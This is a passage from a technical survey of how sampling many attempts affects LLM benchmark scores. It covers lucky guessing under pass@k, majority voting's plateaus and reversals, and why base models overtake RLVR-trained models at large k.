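*Keep Guessing?* reports that the mixture achieves about 93% of the "coverage gains" at k = 1,000 for both models, with 1% of the sampling. That share appears to be the mixture's coverage divided by the model's, so it credits the mixture with the coverage the list achieves by itself. Above the list's 73%, the mixture achieves 18 of the larger model's 24 points of gain (three quarters) and 14 of the smaller model's 21 (two thirds).

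On problems with uncommon answers, the list doesn't help, so the mixture can succeed only through its ten model attempts. In the same data, ten attempts by Llama-3-70B solved about 67% of these problems (0.18 / 0.27), while 1,000 attempts solved at least 89%. For Llama-3-8B, the figures are about 52% and at least 78%. The percentages are rough because there are only about 35 such problems, but the extra sampling did help. The conjecture looks better on MATH as a whole because so many of the answers are common.

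None of this helps a user without the answer key choose among the attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured this problem, partly on the attempts that Brown's group released.

### Two hand checks of the reasoning

Two groups read the reasoning behind correct answers, with nearly opposite results.

Yona and colleagues examined ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best model that fell below their baseline, and found faulty reasoning behind nine of them. In one problem, Josh and Mike cycle toward each other from 13 miles apart. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike, at four fifths of Mike's speed. Josh therefore rides 1.6 miles for every mile Mike rides, and since they cover 13 miles together, Mike rides 5. Pythia-12B's solution stated without justification that Josh rode 2 · 5 = 10 miles. It then set 10 equal to 4x and concluded that x = 5, which is the correct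 answer, although the equation gives x = 2.5.

The correct answers to nine of the ten problems are among the 100 most frequent answers in the training set. This is what we would expect from lucky guessing, though ten problems are too few to prove much. The exception is 73.5, the answer to a problem about two inversely proportional quantities. Pythia-12B's reasoning was wrong there too, but it ended with 42 · 56 / 32, a combination of the three numbers in the question that happens to be correct. A model can evidently also guess by combining the numbers in a question, and a list of frequent answers doesn't account for such guesses.

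Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, all with final answers that matched the answer key. They grouped the problems by how often the model got them right and graded three chains per problem.

| Success rate on the problem | Chains graded | Valid | Invalid | Answer key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
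| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 96 | 6 | 3 |

The three chains in the last column belong to one problem, about the average loss on three horse races. The answer key lists $3, but the correct answer is $3.50. Llama-3-8B sometimes produced $3, so the problem counts as solved in its coverage. Llama-3-70B, the stronger model, never produced $3 in 10,000 attempts, so the problem counts as a failure in its coverage.

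Sampling error can't explain the difference between the two checks. Only one of Pythia-12B's ten chains was valid, and the 95% confidence interval for its true share of valid chains extends only to about 45%. For Llama-3-8B, 96 of 105 chains (91%) were valid.

Model strength and problem difficulty can explain it. Let r be the probability that an attempt reaches the answer by valid reasoning, and g the guess rate. Among correct attempts, the lucky share is

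(1 − r)g / [r + (1 − r)g].

With a guess rate of 1%, a model that reasons its way to the answer half the time gets 1% of its correct attempts by luck. That share rises to 16% on a harder problem, where the model reasons its way to the answer 5% of the time, and to 91% for a weak model that does so once in a thousand attempts. These values of r and g are only illustrations, but the hand checks follow the same pattern. None of the 30 chains on Llama-3-8B's easiest problems was invalid, compared with one of the 12 chains on its hardest problems (leaving out the one with the wrong key) and nine of the ten from Pythia-12B.

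The two checks are hard to compare directly because they used different benchmarks as well as different models. MATH is harder than GSM8K, which lowers r for any model. The GSM8K check also provides little evidence about very rare successes, which produce most of the late growth in a coverage curve. Its hardest group covers all problems with success rates up to 10%, and only four of those problems had a correct key. A model whose reasoning is valid on problems it solves one time in 20 may still be guessing on problems it solves one time in 5,000.

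### Questions about entities

The second dataset in *Keep Guessing?* is EntityQuestions, which turns facts from the open database Wikidata into questions such as "Who is the author of [X]?". Yona and colleagues sampled 128 questions, balanced across the dataset's 24 relations (types of fact, such as authorship or place of birth). They asked two Gemini and two Gemma 2 models to answer each question 1,000 times without reasoning first.

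For these questions, the baseline uses a separate list for each relation. For an athlete's position, the list contains the most frequent positions in the training set, and for a birthplace, it contains the most frequent birthplaces. The list still doesn't depend on which athlete or person the question is about.

All four models gained coverage with more attempts, but the list overtook all of them once k was large enough. The mixture did better than either the models or the list alone. Some relations are hard for the models but have few possible answers, and many of the test answers also appear in the training set.

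Results for Gemini Flash on six of the relations show how much the number of possible answers matters. The training set contains only 52 different answers to "What position does [X] play?", so 52 guesses cover them all. Guessing from the training answers did better than the model on this relation and on the country where something was created, but worse on spouses and children, which have the most different answers (9,608 for children).

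The grading rule may have raised the list's score slightly, because it accepts any answer whose F1, a measure of word overlap, exceeds 0.5. "University of Cambridge" shares two of three words with "University of Oxford", which gives an F1 of 0.67, so a plain version of the rule would accept one for the other. Yona and colleagues inspected the grading by hand and considered it reliable, but even a small rate of false positives adds up over 1,000 guesses, especially when all the guesses are different.

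### Where the baseline stops working

The list never repeats an answer, whereas 1,000 attempts by a model usually contain far fewer than 1,000 different answers. Yona and colleagues chose this deliberately, to test whether large-scale sampling is useful. The comparison is reasonable for that purpose, because if a list that needs no model runs reaches more correct answers than 1,000 runs do, the runs are hard to justify by coverage alone. It is less suitable for estimating how many of a model's successes were luck. For that, a closer comparison would draw answers at random with their training-set frequencies, so that guesses also repeat, or would compare the model and the list at the same number of different answers.

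The baseline also requires a training set with a similar distribution of answers, and many benchmarks have only test questions. Sometimes the answer format can substitute for a training set. On AIME, for example, the range of allowed answers is enough to compute a guessing floor. On MATH, guessing the integers in order from 1 was nearly as good as using the frequency list for the first hundred guesses.

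Free-form answers are harder to handle. Yona and colleagues give the example "Which land mammal has the longest tail?". The answer, giraffe, is not common in the training set of the question's benchmark, but someone could find it by naming one land mammal after another. That requires a list made for this question, and the strength of the baseline depends on the animal knowledge of the person or model writing it.

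### Choosing questions that are hard to guess

Another approach is to pick questions whose answers are hard to guess. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) rated all 24 EntityQuestions relations by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether it is unambiguous. A capital city is easy to guess because there are only about 200, while a spouse could be any of billions of people. They rated seven relations as easy to guess and 17 as hard, but 12 of the hard ones had ambiguous answers. For example, a birthplace can be a city or a country. They used four of the remaining five relations: spouse, author, manufacturer and record label.

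On these relations, all 1,000 sampled attempts were wrong on 56% of the questions across three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models may still have stored some of the answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize correct answers from a model's internal activations. On 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So coverage can understate what a model has stored when answers are hard to guess, although it tends to overstate it when they are guessable.

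The ratings are judgments, and guessing from a list of the most frequent answers would test them. For instance, there are many record labels, but a few large ones represent many musicians, so guessing common labels might succeed more often than the "hard to guess" rating implies.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reasoning before the answer helps a model recall simple facts. Its two benchmarks were questions about the same four relations and SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, using 100 attempts per question. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both benchmarks, often by more at large k than at k = 1.

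When answers are easy to guess, variety alone could explain that pattern, because the reasoning often included lists of candidate answers. This is much less likely when the question asks for a spouse or an author, since a list of candidates helps only if it includes the right name. One of their experiments also found a gain at k = 1, where variety can't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-attempt accuracy on the EntityQuestions relations was 45.7% without reasoning, and 55.4% when its reasoning was replaced with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length.

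A simpler precaution is to limit k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, arguing that a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck. How well this works depends on the number of possible answers. With 32 attempts, uniform guessing finds the correct answer to 3% of problems whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, but to 66% of problems with 30 possible answers and practically all four-option questions.

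Removing multiple-choice questions doesn't rule out guessing either. Chen and colleagues kept MATH-500, a subset of MATH, among the benchmarks in the *INFUSER* curves, and 128 attempts are enough to try the hundred most common answers. Guessing probably doesn't explain the trained model's lead there, but plotting the score from guessing the most common answers alongside the two curves would show how much of each one guessing could match.

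## Majority voting on GSM8K and MATH

Majority voting is a way to choose one answer without the answer key. Despite the name, the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting under the name self-consistency. They expected correct chains of thought, even very different ones, to agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single attempt that always took the most likely token, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled attempts.

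### What the vote converges on

Let p(a) be the probability that one attempt ends in answer a. As the number of attempts K grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches p(a), so majority voting selects the answer the model gives most often. Accuracy on the problem approaches 100% if that answer is correct, but zero if any single wrong answer is more frequent, even when the model often gives the correct one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also covers the case where the correct answer and one wrong answer tie for most frequent, in which each wins half the time.

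The speed depends on the lead γ, the gap in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. Each attempt changes the leader's advantage over a given rival by +1, −1 or 0, and by at least γ on average. A standard inequality for sums of independent terms then limits the chance that this rival catches up to e^(−Kγ²/2). Adding this up over all the rivals, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that with m possible answers the vote returns the most frequent one with probability at least

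1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2).

Majority voting therefore needs many attempts when the correct answer is only slightly more likely than the next most likely answer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that some problems need on the order of 1/γ² attempts, where γ is the gap between the two probabilities, so halving the gap can quadruple the number of attempts.

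### Four worked examples

| Model's behavior on the problem | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | Coverage, 100 attempts | Vote, 100 attempts | Vote in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four options | 25% | 25% | practically 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Knows the answer in 10% of attempts, otherwise guesses among four options | 32.5% | 22.5% | practically 100% | about 82% | 100% |
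| Rarely correct, with errors spread evenly over 950 answers | 5% | 0.1% | 99.4% | about 89% | 100% |
| Often correct, but prefers one wrong answer | 30% | 40% | practically 100% | about 11% | 0% |

**Pure guessing.** If a model guesses evenly among m options, nothing distinguishes the correct option from the others, so it wins the vote with probability 1/m at every K. Pass@k meanwhile goes to 1. Wang and colleagues have a result that looks like this. They asked UL2-20B, the smallest model they tested, whether a coin was still heads up after four flips. It was right 50.4% of the time with one attempt and 50.5% with a vote over 40. (A model that always gave the same answer to each question could also produce these scores.)

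Majority voting doesn't improve accuracy when a model's partial knowledge leaves a tie. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses evenly between the other two stays at 50% accuracy under voting, although ten attempts almost always include the correct option.

Suppose a model knows the answer in 10% of its attempts and guesses evenly among four options in the rest. The correct option gets 10% + 90%/4 = 32.5% of the votes, and each wrong option gets 22.5%. The formula above guarantees that the vote is correct 95% of the time only after 819 attempts, but it overestimates the number needed. A normal approximation gives about 225.

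More than two thirds of the votes for the correct option are lucky guesses, but the guesses are spread evenly across the options, so the 10% decides the result. If the guesses instead favored one wrong option over the correct one by more than about 11 percentage points, that option would win.

**Scattered errors.** A correct answer that appears in only 5% of attempts wins if no wrong answer appears as often. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar case in which an answer with 20% of the attempts wins because the other 80% all differ. In the table, the 5% answer does better at 100 attempts than the 32.5% answer, despite having half the lead, because each wrong answer gets so few votes that random variation rarely puts one ahead.

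Majority voting eventually fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the correct answer and a 40% chance of giving a particular wrong one, and the remaining attempts all give different answers. The vote is then right 30% of the time with one attempt, 36% with five, 11% with 100 and less than 1% with 400. Accuracy rises at first because a few votes are enough to eliminate the scattered answers. After that, the vote is between the two frequent answers, and more attempts make the wrong one more likely to win.

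### What a short list of answers changes

When a model guesses evenly among the options, the correct answer's lead over each wrong answer equals the share of attempts in which the model knows the answer, regardless of the number of options. If the model knows the answer 10% of the time, the lead is 10 points with either four options or 1,000 possible integers. But with 1,000 integers, lucky guesses make up less than 1% of the correct votes, and a majority vote over 100 attempts is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 82% for four options.

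A short list of answers makes the vote noisier and lets the correct answer win mostly on lucky votes. A model can therefore get a high voting score on multiple choice even when most of its attempts contain no valid derivation. But a high voting score still requires some real signal, whereas pass@k can reach 100% on luck alone.

There is one exception, which depends on the benchmark rather than the individual problem. The blind guesser described earlier draws from ten answers at their overall frequencies, and one of those answers is correct for 40% of the problems. Voting raises the guesser's accuracy from 20% to 40% because it always selects the most common answer. Accuracy can't go higher because a vote returns only one answer per problem, whereas coverage counts the whole list of common answers.

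### The plateau on MATH

When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose by more than 15 points, but no method of choosing an answer without the answer key, including a vote weighted by a reward model's scores, gained even one point. At 10,000 attempts, 126 of the 128 problems had at least one correct attempt, but the method that had improved most chose the correct answer for 53.

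Majority voting plateaus because extra attempts rarely change which answer is most common. The extra attempts added about 20 problems to coverage, mostly ones where the correct answer comes up in 1% of attempts or less. Suppose it comes up in 0.1% of attempts and a common mistake in 5%. After 10,000 attempts, the counts are about 10 and 500. Taking 100 times as many attempts multiplies both counts by about 100, so the mistake still wins. A rare correct answer can win only if every wrong answer is even rarer. A hundred votes had already settled most of the problems where the correct answer is common, so only close votes could still change.

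The gap is smaller on GSM8K. Using the attempts Brown's group released, Bay and Yearick calculated that the same model is right 77% of the time on a single attempt and 87% with voting, while its coverage reaches 100%. On 84 of the 128 GSM8K problems, at least three quarters of the attempts were correct, so a wrong answer could not win the vote.

Bay and Yearick also measured how much scattered errors help. They used 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, at each MATH-500 problem. Voting accuracy leveled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, with coverage at 88%. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems. The other 25 points of voting accuracy came from problems where most attempts were wrong but didn't agree on a single wrong answer.

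Newer reasoning models have a smaller gap between majority-vote accuracy and pass@k, at least with few attempts. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open models on 150 questions from recent mathematics competitions. A majority vote over 16 attempts was correct in 78.4% of cases, and at least one attempt was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the attempts only 43% of the time, so perfect selection would have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

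Ma and Zhang then generated eight more responses per question and replaced the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When they required seven of the eight to agree, ordinary reasoning by the same model never changed an answer. This fits the mechanism, since the new responses come from the same distribution as the old ones. Having the model write programs and running them changes the distribution. With six of eight required to agree, the programs corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct ones wrong. Ma and Zhang didn't isolate what caused the improvement.

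### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Majority voting accuracy can fall with more attempts, not just plateau. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-3.5 up to 1,000 times per question on AVERITEC, a fact-checking benchmark with four possible verdicts. Voting accuracy first increased with the number of attempts and then decreased.

They explain this by the mix of easy and hard questions in benchmarks. On one claim, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so more votes helped. On another, it was correct 34% of the time and gave one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so more votes hurt. The benchmark average can rise and then fall because the gains on easy questions and the losses on hard ones happen at different speeds.

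The case of two options makes this precise. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right, and let K be odd. Chen and colleagues show that two further votes change the accuracy on a question by

c × (2p − 1) × [p(1 − p)]^((K+1)/2),

where c depends on K but not on the question. The sign is positive when p is above one half and negative below it. The last factor shrinks faster when p is far from one half, so very easy questions run out of gains while moderately hard ones are still losing accuracy.

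For example, suppose a model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the others. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 8.9 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. From three to five, the changes are +3.4 and −3.5, and from five to seven they are +1.5 and −2.8. Overall accuracy rises from 62.5% with one vote to 64.6% with three, then falls to about 51% with 101 and approaches 50% as votes are added. With more levels of difficulty, accuracy can switch between rising and falling more times. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) includes theoretical cases with infinitely many reversals.

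Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared one attempt with a vote over 64 attempts on the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting raised accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

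The averages rose anyway because the gains were larger than the losses. If a wrong option is the most frequent, the correct one has less than half of the votes, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. If the correct option is the most frequent of four, it may have only slightly more than a quarter of the votes, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

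These results also show that the models weren't guessing evenly, since voting would have changed nothing if they were. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have a stable preference for a particular wrong answer to each question. They estimated that preference from some runs, used it to simulate independent votes, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in other runs where the vote was wrong.

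For GPT-4.1, the preferences accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME, where answers are free-form integers. For five open-weight models, they accounted for nearly all of it on both benchmarks. Spreading the wrong votes evenly would have explained only 34–55% of GPT-4.1's agreement. A long list of possible answers therefore doesn't guarantee scattered errors, and if a problem tends to produce a particular mistake, more votes reinforce it.

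A change in how a model samples can also raise coverage while hurting majority voting. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies power sampling, which favors texts to which the model already assigns high probability. Power sampling increased the total probability of correct attempts, but increased the probability of the strongest wrong answer by more. If the correct answer went from 30% to 35% while the strongest wrong answer went from 28% to 40%, pass@k would improve at every k, but the vote would switch from right to wrong.

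### How the gain depends on the format

The accuracy of a majority vote depends on whether the wrong attempts agree, as well as on how many attempts are correct. *Which Answers Agree?* considers 20 attempts, eight of them correct, and takes a majority vote among nine chosen at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong attempts give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

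On a two-option question, all wrong attempts give the same answer, so the correct answer needs more than half the votes to win. With more options, the wrong votes can split, and the correct answer can win with less than half. Across 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, from SuperGPQA and competition mathematics, *Which Answers Agree?* found that accuracy with nine votes exceeded how often the correct answer had an outright majority by a median of 5.78 points. On SuperGPQA, going from nine votes to 17 added only 0.19 to 0.56 points.

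Voting on mathematical answers also requires deciding which ones are equivalent, because 1/2 and 0.5 should count as votes for the same answer. On MATH-500, extracting only the last boxed expression instead of using a mathematical parser left 36.5% of a small base model's attempts without a usable answer, and voting accuracy fell from 54.92% to 37.36%.

Free text has no short final answer for majority voting to count. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) instead grouped responses by meaning and returned the most central one from the largest group. For three small models, voting over up to 64 attempts raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points on 50 MATH-500 problems, but raised quality on open-ended prompts by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. When one of the models was tested on 200 MATH-500 problems, the gain was 8.5 percentage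 points.

Nearly all the open-ended responses to a prompt fell into one group, so there was little to vote between. Raising the temperature made the responses more varied but lowered their quality, for a net loss of 0.64 points.

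## Base models overtaking trained models at large k

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had higher pass@k than their base models at small k, including at k = 1, but that the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

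Guessing could produce the same curves. If training makes a model's answers more consistent, the base model will try more different answers and find more of the correct ones by luck. This is plausible on the OMEGA probability problems, which have only 30 different answers.

### The comparison in three domains

| Domain | Starting models | Benchmarks | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 | A final answer that matches the key |
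| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ | A program that passes all the tests |
| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision | A final answer that matches the key |

Yue and colleagues sampled 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME and AMC, two small sets of competition problems. Only the mathematics comparison uses base models in the strict sense, because the starting models for code and visual reasoning had already learned to follow instructions or to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

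On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guessing is a less convincing explanation there than on most mathematics benchmarks, because Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers. But the extra training used only GSM8K and MATH problems, so the trained model may have lost coverage partly because Minerva is so different from them.

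The loss also depends on how long the model is trained. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even in their own data, the base model doesn't always score higher at large k. They also compared six RLVR algorithms, and three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) were slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 on these test problems. All six were slightly ahead on MATH-500.

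### Ruling out lucky answers

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. A program that guessed 1,024 random integers from 0 to 999 for each problem would also solve about 19, so these counts alone are weak evidence of either model's ability.

To limit lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from the visual benchmarks. For AIME, they had the base model answer each problem many times without reasoning. If it was right occasionally, but in less than about 5% of attempts, they treated the problem as guessable and dropped it. The curves showed a similar trend on the 18 remaining problems. The filter can't catch every lucky answer, because a model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

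For each problem that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, they therefore read the chains of thought behind the correct answers and checked whether at least one was valid.

| Problems with at least one valid chain | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 (plus one unclear case) | 4 of 6 |
| Visual reasoning | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

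One valid solution is enough to show that a model can solve a problem by reasoning, and most of these problems have one. But the samples are small, and five out of six is compatible with a true share as low as 36%. The checks also don't isolate the problems that decide the crossover, those that the starting model solves and the trained model never does. On AIME, the starting model produced valid reasoning for five rarely solved problems and the trained model for four. That difference is too small to show that the crossover would still occur if only valid reasoning counted.

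It can also be hard to say whether a chain is valid. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model chose a sound method, which begins by adding the number of owners of each item. The sum 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 is 2,024, but the model wrote 1,924. It then needed 437 + 2 × 234, which is 905, but wrote 805. The two errors cancel, so it reached the correct answer, 73. The model wasn't guessing blindly, but a strict grader would reject its solution.

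### The test on code

In the data of Yue and colleagues, the crossover appears on code as well as on mathematics. Guessing alone can't easily explain this, because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Wrong programs do sometimes pass their tests, though, and guessing may still widen the gap in mathematics.

The difference on code may come from only a few problems. Yue and colleagues list which of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems each model solved. The starting model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one. If each of these five problems were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time. The full benchmark has 279 problems, so the complete curves are stronger evidence than this subset.

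### The opposite result on LiveCodeBench

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. It also cites a contrary result on LiveCodeBench v6 from *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen et al., 2025), where the trained 7-billion-parameter model kept a lead of about 10 points up to 1,024 attempts.

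After training, the model solved 30 problems on LiveCodeBench v5 and 23 on v6 that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts.

Wen and colleagues take this as support for the view that base models do well at large k by guessing. If so, the starting model should lose its advantage where guessing is hard, and it had no advantage on LiveCodeBench v6. But Yue and colleagues found a crossover on an earlier version of the same benchmark. Both groups used tests to judge programs, so the answer format can't explain why their results differ.

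The type of starting model doesn't explain it either. *AceReason-Nemotron* started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's solutions. DeepCoder-14B, one of the code models that Yue and colleagues tested, started from the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model.

The training was different, though. *AceReason-Nemotron* used about 49,000 mathematics problems and then 8,520 programming problems, concentrating on harder problems as training went on. It also selected strong test suites, after finding that wrong programs could pass the tests in DeepCoder's training data. Any of these choices might matter, but neither paper compares them well enough to settle the question.

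### A crossover on formal proofs

Guessing is even less likely to succeed when the answer is a proof in Lean. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO and tested it on 200 held-out theorems. GRPO substantially raised pass@k for k from 1 to 16, but at large k (the tests went up to 512), the trained model did worse than the starting model. The size of the loss is uncertain because the test used only 200 theorems, but lucky answers can't explain it.

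He and colleagues found that GRPO tends to reinforce correct proofs that the model already considers likely, and almost never reinforces the least likely ones. Those rare proofs matter most at large k. Suppose training multiplies a success rate by 1.2. If the rate was one half, this adds 10 points to pass@1 and practically nothing to pass@512. If it was 1 in 512, pass@512 rises by about 7 points while pass@1 barely changes.

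They then gave less reward to correct proofs that the model was already likely to produce. This raised pass@k at large k but lowered it slightly at k = 1 and 2. During one pass through 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the starting model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and their best variant 8,065. The loss at large k therefore seems to come from a particular training method, which researchers can change.

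*Reasoning with Sampling* supports the conclusion of Yue and colleagues without relying on large k. It uses power sampling, which favors likely texts, to draw single answers from base models. With this method, the base models were nearly as accurate as the GRPO models on MATH-500 and more accurate on HumanEval's programming problems, although the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. A single attempt is unlikely to succeed by luck on either benchmark, so much of GRPO's improvement at k = 1 seems to come from abilities the base model already has.

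### Checking whether the curves really cross

Two plotted curves can cross by chance, so Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, looked at the difference between the trained model's pass@k and the starting model's on the same problems, with a confidence band that covers all values of k at once. Yang counted a crossover as statistically supported only if the band was entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

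Yang applied this test to four of the trained mathematics models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a different set of 1,000 mathematics problems. All four pairs of curves crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the crossover for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model narrowly met the criterion, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested.

The other crossovers may still be real, since the test often misses small losses. Yang estimates that detecting one such loss reliably would take about 8,000 problems. The 1,000 problems didn't include any from Minerva, so the 9-point gap there remains untested.

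For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per attempt.

| Trained model | Lead over starting model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

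These tasks are at least partly guessable, because the grading compares final answers with a key and the set includes AIME problems. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which kept its 10-point lead on LiveCodeBench v6, loses nearly all of its lead here. Lucky answers could have closed the gap. But both models may also have had little left to gain by k = 128, since the starting model already solved 74% of these problems per attempt on average.

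The token limit can also determine whether a crossover appears. On the 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossover for DeepScaleR with 8,000 tokens per attempt, a visible but unsupported one with 16,000, and a supported one with 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's attempts but only 12.2% of the trained model's, which made the starting model look weaker than it was.

The same problem affects code. On 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, Yang found no supported crossover for DeepScaleR or ProRL when attempts were limited to 8,000 tokens. A 2,000-token limit cut off more of the trained models' attempts, and both then scored below their starting model at every k up to 64.

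Cover@τ helps explain crossovers. As k grows, pass@k gives more weight to low thresholds, so a trained model with higher Cover@τ than its base model at high thresholds but lower Cover@τ at very low ones can lead at small k and fall behind at large k. Yang and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) both prove that the pass@k curves can't cross more often than the Cover@τ curves do. But a success rate of one in 500 counts the same in both scores whether it comes from luck or from rare valid reasoning.

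### The problems that training loses

Yang also found that training didn't make hard problems harder in general. When the starting model solved a problem only once in 128 or 256 attempts and the trained model could still solve it, the trained model was typically two to seven times as likely to do so. The loss at large k came from other problems, the 2–3% of those solved by the starting model that the trained model never solved. The trained model nearly always finished its attempts at these, but kept giving the same wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake.

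The starting model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Blind guessing is unlikely to explain the starting model's success on the second problem, because 14 in 128 is about a hundred times the success rate of guessing a random integer from 0 to 999.

Luck is a more plausible explanation when the starting model solved a problem only once. A model that guesses many different answers will sometimes hit the right one, and it will stop doing so when training makes its answers more consistent. The final answers alone can't show whether training removed a rare valid solution or only stopped the lucky guesses.

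Yang gave the trained model up to the first 4,096 tokens of a successful attempt by the starting model and asked it to continue. The trained model still failed on most of the lost problems. Yang concludes that training had strongly reinforced the wrong approach. But the opening would also help little if the original attempt had reached the answer by luck, and someone would have to read the attempts to find out whether that happened.

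Valid solutions can also disappear, as the Lean results show. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* calculates that with groups of eight, every attempt fails 92% of the time on a problem with a 1% success rate. Meanwhile, updates from other problems may make a rare solution even rarer before GRPO ever rewards it.

Yang's longest pass@k curves are for versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained in several ways and tested on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at about k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions, stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

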